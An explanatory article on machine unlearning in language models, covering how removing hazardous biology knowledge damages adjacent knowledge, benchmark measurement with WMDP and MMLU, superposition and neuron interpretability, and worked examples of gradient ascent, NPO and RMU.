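# Side effects of removing knowledge from language models, and what they show about how entangled that knowledge is

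## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a trained model?

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques that change a trained language model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge and keeps the rest. In AI safety the usual target is hazardous biology. A developer wants a model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen but can still explain how a vaccine works. In practice, unlearning tends to damage other knowledge and skills too, first in ordinary biology and sometimes in general writing and reasoning. This damage limits how far developers can use unlearning. It may also be a sign of entanglement, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure inside the network.

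### Weights, activations and loss

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It does this with simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number called a weight, adds the products and passes the result through a fixed function. A fairly small modern model has about seven billion weights. Its neurons are arranged in a few dozen layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. As the model processes a text, the layers compute numbers called activations, which change with every token while the weights stay the same.

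Training sets a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text and computes a loss, which is a penalty for a poor prediction. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This process doesn't assign each fact to its own place in the model. A paragraph on influenza and a paragraph on cookery adjust the same billions of weights, so a developer who later wants to remove what the model learned about influenza has no separate entry to delete.

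### Refusal, filtering and unlearning

Most developers begin with refusal training, in which they train the model on examples of declining dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and adversarial prompts can get past the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the main public test of hazardous knowledge, gives this as the reason for wanting a stronger method.

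Data filtering happens before training. The developer leaves text on the subject out of the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models this way in *Deep Ignorance*. The developer has to decide what to filter before the expensive part of the work. Filtering also removes the good uses of a concept that has both good and bad ones, as *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out.

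Unlearning changes the weights of a model that has already been trained. Researchers disagree about how much this achieves. The Center for AI Safety, in its announcement *The WMDP Benchmark*, described unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", in contrast to safeguards that train a model to withhold it. *ConceptGuard*, written after several groups had found signs that current methods may only obscure the knowledge, treats unlearning as "a candidate, not a settled solution". Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "unlearning" should refer only to removing the influence of an exactly specified set of training data, and they class work on hazardous biology as suppressing a capability. The broader usage has persisted, and the dispute matters most when choosing what to compare an altered model with.

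### Why biology is hard to fence off

By 2025 the large developers were saying publicly that their models might soon give real help to someone attempting a biological attack. O'Brien and colleagues collect several of these statements. Google DeepMind expected that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's critical level for helping novices within months. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out significant assistance to people with basic scientific training. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Unlearning is attractive here because a user who tricks a model into cooperating gains little if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

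It is hard to decide which knowledge to remove. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. General biology, such as that in a school textbook, is green and should stay. Expert knowledge, such as advanced virology, is yellow, and instructions for a weapon are red. They plan to get rid of the red by removing the yellow, but people who develop vaccines and gene therapies rely on yellow knowledge. For example, Li and colleagues count viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells, as an emerging risk but also acknowledge their significant medical benefits. They did not try unlearning for chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

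Choosing a narrower target would not solve the problem. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a harmful ability by combining facts that are harmless individually. If a developer removes only the harmful ability, those facts remain, but removing them too would also remove medical knowledge. Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users the altered model and vetted researchers the full one. The altered model would lose just as much medical knowledge, but only ordinary users would have to do without it.

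### Forget set and retain set

A developer specifies the knowledge to remove with a forget set and what the model should keep with a retain set, each a collection of text or questions. In the textbook version, the retain set is all the training data, *D*, minus the forget set, *F*. Real retain sets are much smaller, because few researchers can get a model's whole training data or afford to process it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes the usual substitute, a mixture of general text, such as Wikipedia articles, and text close to the target, such as harmless academic papers when the target is hazardous biology.

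Adjacent knowledge is harmless knowledge close in subject to the target. A side effect is any unintended loss of ability outside the target, whether in adjacent subjects or distant ones. Barez and colleagues call the absence of such losses "locality".

For their biology forget set, Li and colleagues used the research papers from which they had drawn their test questions, and they assembled a matching retain set of general biology papers. They left that retain set unused because their method, RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on text about the target, worked better with plain Wikipedia text. Retain material too similar to the forget set interfered with the removal. As a result, nothing in the procedure specifically protected ordinary biology knowledge.

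### The never-trained model

The classical standard for successful unlearning is a model that never saw the forget set. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines this ideal as *A*(*R*), the model that the original training procedure *A* produces from the retain set *R* alone. Because training involves chance, such as random starting weights, Yoon and colleagues compare distributions of models. Unlearning is exact if the altered model follows the same distribution as a retrained one, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance.

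Hardly anyone can make this comparison for large models, because retraining costs too much and, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), outsiders cannot obtain a company's training data. O'Brien and colleagues come closest for biology. They trained models of identical design on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and others on data without the flagged documents. The filtered models are still only a rough substitute for a model trained on everything except the forget set, because their strong filter used a list of keywords and discarded more than 8% of all documents.

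The standard changes what counts as damage. If unlearning should match a model trained without the forget set, it should sometimes remove harmless knowledge too, whereas the 2025 survey more or less states the goal as a model that forgets the target and loses nothing else. Suppose a model learned how viruses enter cells partly from textbooks and partly from papers in the forget set. A model trained without those papers would answer somewhat fewer questions on viral entry, though the subject is harmless and belongs in any medical course. An unlearning method that left the score unchanged would have kept part of what the papers taught. Yoon and colleagues make the same argument about mathematics. A model that has to forget a set of worked solutions may keep the skill it gained from them only if a model trained without them would have that skill anyway.

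A model never trained on the target material will still get some questions about it right by reasoning from general knowledge, so the lowest possible score on those questions can be too low.

The total loss of medical knowledge is a poor measure of how well a technique removes weapons knowledge, because a model never trained on the weapons text might lack some of the same medical knowledge. No technique could avoid that part of the loss. Only the rest is due to the technique, and researchers can't separate the two without a model never trained on that text for comparison. A developer who wants a model that is good at medicine and useless for weapons may still reasonably care about the total loss, wherever the medical knowledge came from.

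### What WMDP and MMLU measure

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) as a stand-in test for hazardous knowledge. The current version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. The first release had 4,157, a figure some sources still cite. Academics and consultants in each field wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

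Li and colleagues left out whatever their experts judged sensitive, so the WMDP questions test knowledge closely related to the dangerous material. They concentrated on knowledge useful for attack, because making a model forget biosafety rules has no benefit. To check whether the public questions were a good enough substitute for sensitive ones, they tested one model before and after unlearning on 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on the private questions stayed close to accuracy on the public ones. WMDP does not test whether a model can plan or carry out anything. Li and colleagues think a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a high score does not by itself mean that a model is dangerous.

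A model with no hazardous knowledge would also not necessarily score 25% on the benchmark, as random guessing would. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model could score well above chance by using such cues. A model that scores 25% after unlearning may have lost the ability to use those cues as well as its knowledge of biology. They therefore used a reduced set of 868 questions, excluding those that three other models could answer from the options alone.

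The usual test of what the model keeps is MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice material for medical licensing and graduate entrance exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, again with four options each. People without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 90%. They left out free writing because it is hard to grade, so a model could lose much of its fluency with little change in its MMLU score.

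### Reading a trade-off

The retain-forget trade-off is how much of the ability it was meant to keep a model loses for a given amount of forgetting.

| | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64% | 60% |
| After method A | 30% | 59% |
| After method B | 30% | 52% |

Both methods lowered the target score by 34 points. Method A is the clear choice on these figures because it lowered the MMLU score by only 1 point, while method B lowered it by 8. That is about 0.03 and 0.24 MMLU points lost for each point removed from the target score. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so the original model scored 35 points above chance, and method B erased nearly a quarter of that margin.

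In practice, methods seldom reach the same forget score, which makes it harder to choose between them. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports tests on a Llama model with eight billion weights that had to forget facts about invented authors. One method lowered the score on the forget set by 6.3 points and on the retain set by 1.5. Another lowered them by 22.9 and 15.8 points. The first method lost fewer retain points for each forget point, but it left most of the target knowledge in place. Researchers therefore try each method at many settings and compare the resulting curves. The ratio between the two losses can change along a curve. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), applying a method more strongly lowers the forget score further but often breaks the model.

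An average can also hide where the losses fall. EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for testing software, lists 14,042 questions in the test set, of which 720 are in virology, medical genetics, and high school and college biology. Method A's one-point loss is about 140 questions. If all of them are in those four subjects, the model's biology score drops by nearly 20 points, compared with 8 for method B if its losses are spread evenly over the test. A medical school would then do better with method B, but it couldn't tell that from the table.

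When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, its MMLU average slipped from 58.1% to 57.1%. Its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the score expected from random guessing. Virology has only 166 questions, or 1.2% of the test, so a 26.5-point fall there lowers the average by roughly 0.3 points.

Even the virology score is an imperfect measure. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 of the virology questions by hand and found errors in 57, compared with an estimated 6.5% of questions across MMLU. The official answer was wrong for about a third of the sample. A strong Llama model scored 57% on the full sample and 93% on the questions without errors. Because wrong official answers lower a knowledgeable model's score, the recorded drop for Zephyr-7B probably understates how much virology knowledge it lost.

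O'Brien and colleagues report one score for high school and college biology and another for the 53 non-biology subjects. They exclude virology and medical genetics from both because these subjects overlap with WMDP, so neither score covers the adjacent knowledge closest to the target.

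## Why would unrelated knowledge share the same weights?

Part of the virology knowledge that Zephyr-7B lost under RMU is easy to explain, because a virology exam and a paper on dangerous viruses cover many of the same facts. It is harder to explain why removing one subject would hurt a model's answers in an unrelated one. The explanation depends on what links the two. Facts can be linked by logic, by the text the model learned them from, or by the way the network stores them.

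### Logic, text and storage

A logical link exists when one fact follows from others. A model that knows that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas can work out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To make the model fail on that question, a developer has to remove one of the two simpler facts, and both have other uses. Models do seem to answer such questions in steps. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of neurons in a Llama model that handle the intermediate step from a city to its state, and they could change the final answer by adjusting those neurons. Barez and colleagues observed that hazardous biology presents the same problem, since a model may rebuild a dangerous conclusion from harmless premises. Storing each fact separately would not prevent this, because the model could still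 combine them.

Statistical links come from the training text. A research paper on viruses also contains formal English, statistical reasoning and laboratory routine, and a model that trains on it learns all of these together. If a developer later puts the paper in the forget set, nothing in it marks which part of each sentence the model should forget. Developers can weaken these links by choosing texts carefully, for instance by adding papers in the same style on harmless subjects to the retain set.

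A structural link exists when the network uses the same weights, or the same directions in its activations, for two pieces of knowledge. Related subjects often have structural links because they can use the same computations, but unrelated facts can have them too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps produce the word "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Neither fact follows from the other, and few texts are likely to have discussed both. If a developer switched that neuron off while removing knowledge of cybersecurity, the model would probably become slightly less likely to name John as the Gospel's author.

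### Superposition

The best-known explanation for why unrelated knowledge shares weights is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts, or features, than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an article in the online Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained networks small enough to examine completely. One had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons, according to the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

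The activations of two neurons are two numbers, so they mark a point on a plane. Two neurons can represent more than two concepts if each concept corresponds to a direction on the plane instead of having its own neuron. For example, five concepts could point in evenly spaced directions, 72 degrees apart. Later layers can test for a concept by measuring how far the activations extend in its direction. When only "dog" is active, at strength 1, the test for "dog" gives 1, the tests for its two neighbours give 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the other two tests give −0.81. A threshold of 0.5 would remove all four false readings.

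The scheme fails when two concepts are active together. Suppose "dog" and "heart" lie on either side of "apple" and a text mentions both. Their activations partly cancel, so the tests for "dog" and "heart" each give only 0.19. The test for "apple", which the text never mentions, gives 0.62.

Errors like this do little harm if the concepts rarely appear together. If each of the five appears independently in one text in a thousand, only about one in five hundred of the texts that contain any of them will contain two or more. A network can therefore do better on average by crowding in rare concepts than by leaving them out. Crowding also does less harm in a large network. The activations that pass between layers in Llama 3.1 8B are lists of 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the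 two-neuron example.

On this account, the network stores unrelated concepts in the same weights because they rarely occur in the same text. If so, a developer couldn't guess from the subject matter which other knowledge unlearning might damage.

Superposition became popular partly because it explained why many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition and polysemanticity are easy to confuse, but the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons.

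Sharing weights does not by itself make knowledge hard to separate. Suppose two neurons represent two concepts, one activating the neurons at (0.7, 0.7) and the other at (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but these directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere. Deleting either neuron would damage both concepts, whereas an edit aimed at the first direction would leave the second alone, even though it changed weights that both concepts use.

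### A memory small enough to work by hand

A simple model of storage shows how much damage an overlap does. Let W be a matrix, meaning a grid of weights, that works as a memory. Multiplying W by a list of numbers called a key gives another list, the answer. In a real network, the key would be the activations that a question produces in one layer, and the answer would be what that layer passes on. The memory holds three items:

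- k₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the target, with answer v₁
- k₂ = (1, 0, 0), harmless, with answer v₂
- k₃ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), harmless, with answer v₃

Each key has length 1. The overlap between two keys is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 1 for keys that point the same way and 0 for keys at right angles. Here k₁ · k₂ = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and k₁ · k₃ = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The two harmless keys do not overlap.

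To make the model forget the target, the developer adds a change D to the matrix so that the answer to k₁ becomes zero, which requires D k₁ = −v₁. Many changes would do this. The smallest, measured by the sum of squared entries, is D = −v₁k₁ᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j is minus the i-th number in v₁ times the j-th number in k₁. This is the smallest change because each row of D must have a particular dot product with k₁, and the shortest row that does points along k₁.

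For any other key k, this change adds −(k₁ · k)v₁ to the answer. The answer to k₂ becomes v₂ − 0.6v₁, and the answer to k₃ becomes v₃ − 0.48v₁. The change has subtracted part of the target's answer from both harmless answers, which contained none of it, in proportion to each key's overlap with k₁.

Now suppose the developer protects k₂ by requiring its answer to stay the same. Because k₂ is (1, 0, 0), the first column of D has to be zero, so the edit can act on k₁ only through its second entry, 0.8. The smallest suitable change is −v₁ times the row (0, 1.25, 0), since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. This edit is 1.25 times as large as the first. The second entry of k₃ is 0.6, so the answer to k₃ becomes v₃ − (1.25 × 0.6)v₁ = v₃ − 0.75v₁.

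The developer can protect k₃ as well, with the row (0, 1.25, −0.94).

| Protected keys | Size of edit | Shift in answer to k₂ | Shift in answer to k₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −0.60v₁ | −0.48v₁ |
| k₂ | 1.25 | 0 | −0.75v₁ |
| k₂ and k₃ | 1.56 | 0 | 0 |

The third edit, in the last row, looks successful on the keys in the table, but it shifts the answer for a fourth key, (0, 0, 1), by 0.94v₁, even though that key does not overlap with the target. The first edit leaves that answer unchanged. If the developer protects this key too, no edit can remove the target, because the three protected keys together fix every column of the matrix, so D must be zero.

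The more the target key overlaps with a protected key, the larger the edit needed to remove the target, and protecting some knowledge can move the damage to whatever the developer left unprotected. The size of the edit rises steeply as the overlap approaches 1. An overlap of 0.6 with one protected key makes the edit a quarter larger. An overlap of 0.99 makes it about seven times as large, because only a small part of the target key lies outside the protected direction. This may be why Li and colleagues found that retain material too similar to the forget set interfered with the removal, although their method works differently from this edit.

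Superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, makes the problem worse. A memory with three-number keys can hold independent answers for at most three keys. Similarly, the directions of concepts in superposition cannot all be independent, so there may be no edit that removes one concept and leaves every harmless one exactly unchanged. Edits to real networks can be less exact than edits to this memory. Real networks apply thresholds between layers, so a small shift may not affect the final answer, and the unwanted answer need not become exactly zero.

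### The cost of a small training step

Unlearning methods usually change a model through many small training steps, and a similar dot product predicts the damage from each one. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set. Let g_F be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_R the gradient of the loss on the retain set. Each is a list with one number per weight. Gradient ascent adds s × g_F to the weights, where s is a small number called the step size. To a first approximation,

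change in retain loss ≈ s × (g_F · g_R).

The forget loss rises by about s × (g_F · g_F), so the retain loss rises by about (g_F · g_R) / (g_F · g_F) for each unit rise in the forget loss. This ratio is the retain-forget trade-off for a single small step, measured in loss.

In a model with two weights, where g_F = (3, 1), g_R = (1, −1) and s = 0.01, the forget loss rises by 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.1 and the retain loss rises by 0.01 × (3 − 1) = 0.02. The change to the first weight raises the retain loss by 0.03, and the change to the second lowers it by 0.01. If g_R were (1, −3), these two effects would cancel and the retain loss would not change, even though both bodies of knowledge depend on both weights. If the dot product of g_F and g_R were negative, forgetting would improve the model on the retain set.

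The retain gradient is an average over many texts, so it can hide a loss in one subject. A product near zero may mean that the model gets worse at no subject, or that a loss in medicine offsets a gain in law. To tell these cases apart, developers have to compute the product separately for each subject.

The formula also shows when two texts interfere. For one weight matrix and one token, the gradient is the product of two lists: the activations that enter the matrix, and an error signal that gives the direction in which the matrix's output should move. The dot product of two such gradients equals the overlap of their activations times the overlap of their error signals. If two tokens' activations overlap by 0.6 but their error signals overlap by only 0.1, the gradients interfere by just 0.06, before allowing for their lengths. A sentence about viruses and a sentence about cookery may use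 very different technical words, but they share articles, commas and verb endings. Because these ordinary tokens appear alongside the technical ones, gradient ascent on the virus sentence raises the loss on both, which damages grammar that every subject uses.

The approximation holds only for small steps. If a model had already minimized its loss on the retain set, its retain gradient would be zero and the formula would predict no damage. Damage would still appear after more steps, or one large one, because the retain loss rises in every direction from its minimum. This part of the damage grows with the square of the step size, so a small dot product at the start does not guarantee a small side effect at the end.

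### How mixed are the neurons?

For several years, most researchers assumed that individual neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be worth interpreting. Anthropic (2023) stated that the neuron had turned out not to be a natural unit for human understanding, and many groups began training separate models to untangle the activations instead. There was already some evidence that the mixing varied by layer. Gurnee and colleagues searched for more than 100 features in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and found many features in superposition in the early layers but apparently dedicated neurons in the middle layers.

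In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested the pessimistic view again in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Earlier work had mostly classified a neuron by the texts that made it fire. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what it contributes to the model's output. A neuron multiplies its activation, which varies with the text, by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. They interpreted these lists with a tool they call the J-lens, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

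In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A fact therefore seems to consist of many readable parts.

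The 1% figure is only the share of sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts together. The "John" neuron adds the same name in both settings. An automated description of what makes it fire doesn't mention the name, so the older approach would not have revealed this function. The neuron isn't mixed in the sense the 1% figure measures, but it still connects a hacking tool with the Bible. A network could therefore score perfectly on this test even if a great many of its facts depended on the same neurons.

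Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, reached broadly similar conclusions that autumn. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of mixing. He says the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 responds to V-shaped outlines, which cat faces and car fronts share. He also did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that nearly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

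*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, tested a related claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those sub-networks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

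According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and objected that its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose.

The 1% and 90% figures come from different tests of whether a unit has one meaning, and they measure different things. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists several such tests, including whether the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role, and notes that the same unit can pass one and fail another.

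Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and that he now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 to have one main meaning. The network is the same, so the change comes from the tools and the standard of judgement. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, warns that comparing the old 1.7% with the new 90% is not like for like.

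The number of neurons at work also depends on the task. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for how it makes a verb agree with its subject in simple template sentences. Preserving all of a model's predictions takes far more. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If the neurons needed for two unrelated tokens were chosen at random, over a fifth of those needed for one would also be needed for the other, even in the largest Gemma model.

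The new work weakens the idea that a network mixes its knowledge arbitrarily, but it does not imply that a developer can remove a subject cleanly. If a fact depends on many neurons that each represent a related concept, other facts about those concepts probably depend on them too. For example, in a network of 10,000 neurons where each fact uses 100, two facts whose neurons are chosen at random would share one on average. If both facts belong to the same subject and their neurons come from the same 500, they would share 20 on average. Disabling the first fact's neurons would then remove a fifth of the second fact's neurons, but only a hundredth of the neurons used by a fact from another subject.

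If weights are reused this way, removing hazardous biology would be most likely to damage ordinary biology, with smaller losses in distant subjects. Shone and Dunlap's companion study, as Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026) reports, suggests that knowledge may connect with other subjects inside a model, so an attempt to remove part of it can affect information that nobody meant to erase. Nanda worries that researchers may understand only some of what a neuron does, and that a neuron with a plain meaning may do something quite different in combination with others. A developer who disabled a neuron labelled "virus" could still be surprised by what stopped working. Finding shared neurons also doesn't prove that they cause the damage, which would take a controlled experiment that varies the sharing and keeps everything else the same.

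## How do unlearning methods change a model, and where does the damage enter?

Most unlearning methods do not look for the neurons that hold a subject. The developer writes a loss function that is low when the model has forgotten, and training changes whichever weights lower it fastest. The loss usually has this form:

total loss = forget term + α × retain term

The forget term depends on how the model handles the forget set, the retain term depends on how it handles the retain set, and α is the weight on the retain term. An ability that neither set exercises can get worse without changing the total loss, so nothing in the training preserves it. The main methods differ mostly in their forget terms.

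### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent uses the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. If p is the probability the model gives to the next token of a text it should forget, normal training minimizes −log p and gradient ascent minimizes log p. The hope is that this roughly undoes the steps that taught the model those texts (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, *Negative Preference Optimization*, 2024).

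The problem is that log p has no lowest value. The training loss is 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, 9.2 at one in ten thousand and 18.4 at one in a hundred million. At one in a hundred, the model almost never produces the token, so for practical purposes it has forgotten. Yet lowering p from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand is rewarded as much as lowering it from certainty to one in a hundred.

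Gradient ascent's updates also get larger as the model forgets. The model's last layer computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent lowers the true token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This factor rises from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple classifier, that the weights therefore move away from their starting values at a steady rate for as long as training continues.

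This loss lowers the probability of the true token but doesn't specify which tokens should gain it, so a nonsense word satisfies the loss as well as a sensible one. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) warns that raising the loss on grammar words can also damage general language ability. A model trained with gradient ascent may therefore lose the ability to finish a sentence along with the name of a virus.

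Zhang and colleagues saw this happen on TOFU, a test in which a model first learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors, the model was closest at the sixth training step to one that had never been trained on them, and it deteriorated sharply after that. Stopping at the best step would help, but they found no pattern that predicted when it would come. Training past that step also makes the forgetting less successful, because the goal is to match a model never trained on these authors, which would answer questions about them fluently but wrongly.

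### Gradient difference

Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

loss = −L(forget set) + L(retain set)

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng et al., 2024), the paper that introduced the invented authors, also tested a variant called KL minimization, whose retain term measures how far the model's predictions on retain text have moved from the original model's. In its tests, methods that used retain data did better than those that didn't. But even with a retain term, the forget term has no lowest value, and models with access to retain data still sometimes began to write gibberish after two passes through the forget set. When asked about an invented author's plans, one model started a sentence and then repeated the word "running".

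A small example shows how the two terms act on shared weights. Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "In the assay, the virus binds to…" and the retain set contains "In the patient, the virus binds to…". The model has one weight each for "virus", "assay" and "patient", and all three start at 1. Its score for the correct next word is the sum of the weights for the words present, so both sentences score 2. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts this score to a probability of 0.88.

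In the first training step, with a step size of 1, the forget term lowers the weights for "virus" and "assay" by 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 each. The retain term raises the weights for "virus" and "patient" by the same amount. The two changes to "virus" cancel, which leaves the weights at 1 for "virus", 0.88 for "assay" and 1.12 for "patient". The probability of the right word falls slightly in the forget sentence and rises slightly in the retain sentence, as the developer wanted. Both changes in probability come entirely from the weights for "assay" and "patient", which the sentences don't share.

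The two terms no longer balance in the second step. The forget term now pushes with a strength of 0.13, because the model has become a little worse at the forget sentence, while the retain term pushes with only 0.11. The weight for "virus" begins to fall, and it falls faster at each of the next several steps. The table also includes a third sentence, "In the herd, the virus binds to…", which is in neither set. Its weight for "herd" stays at 1 throughout.

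| Probability of the right word | "Assay" (forget set) | "Patient" (retain set) | "Herd" (neither set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| After 1 step | 87% | 89% | 88% |
| After 10 steps | 1% | 67% | 37% |
| After 20 steps | Almost 0% | 50% | 0.3% |

By the tenth step the model has forgotten the target, and further steps only do damage. The retain sentence settles at 50% because the weight for "patient" keeps rising to make up for the weight for "virus". No weight rises to compensate in the sentence about the herd. The model loses veterinary knowledge in this example because that knowledge shares a weight with the target and isn't in the retain set.

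The first steps can be more damaging than this when the retain term compares the model with its original version, as in KL minimization. The two are identical at the start, so the retain term's gradient is zero and only the forget term moves the shared weights. The retain term can therefore repair damage only after it has begun. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes this imbalance in its own method, which trains a model to decline questions about the target. The forget gradient dominates early in training, and the retain gradient takes over later. This shift depends on a forget loss with a lower bound, which gradient difference lacks.

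### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow the runaway. They took an existing method that trains a model to prefer good answers to bad ones, and kept only the part about bad answers. If p is now the probability of a whole forget answer and p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, the loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

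averaged over the forget set, where β is a positive number the developer chooses. As p approaches zero, so does the loss, and it can't go lower. The gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

The weight equals 1 at the start, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, the weight drops to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start. With β close to zero, the weight barely drops, and NPO is nearly the same as gradient ascent.

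A small β can still work for long answers, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token of a 20-token answer becomes a third as likely, the answer becomes about 3.5 billion times less likely. Even with β = 0.1, the weight is then 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple setting, gradient ascent moves the weights at a steady rate, while NPO moves them by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the drift slows but doesn't stop. On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method they tested that could forget 10% of the authors convincingly and keep most of the model's other abilities. After this unlearning, the model's wrong answers were fluent and followed the same templates as the right ones.

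Giving more weight to the retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point, after which forgetting got worse again. To explain the improvement, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, and that the resulting model resembles one never trained on them.

In the virus example, 20 steps of NPO with β = 1 and the same retain term bring the forget sentence down to 3%. The retain sentence ends at 93%, compared with 50% under gradient difference. The harmless sentence about the herd ends at 60%, which is much better than 0.3% but still a loss of 28 points. NPO limits how far the shared weight moves, but it has no mechanism for detecting that the weight is shared.

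### RMU

RMU leaves the model's output alone and works on its activations. Before training, the developer draws a list of random numbers, u, scales it to length 1 and keeps it fixed from then on. The forget term pushes the activations on forget text towards this direction, and the retain term holds the activations on retain text where they were:

forget term = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget texts

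retain term = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain texts

M(t) is the list of activations that a chosen layer produces at token t, M₀(t) is the list the original model produces there, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The number c scales the entries in the target list. Li and colleagues chose a large target because their experiments suggested that later layers process unusually large activations poorly. They update only the chosen layer and the two before it, so most of the network is unchanged, and the later layers receive scrambled input whenever the text resembles the forget set.

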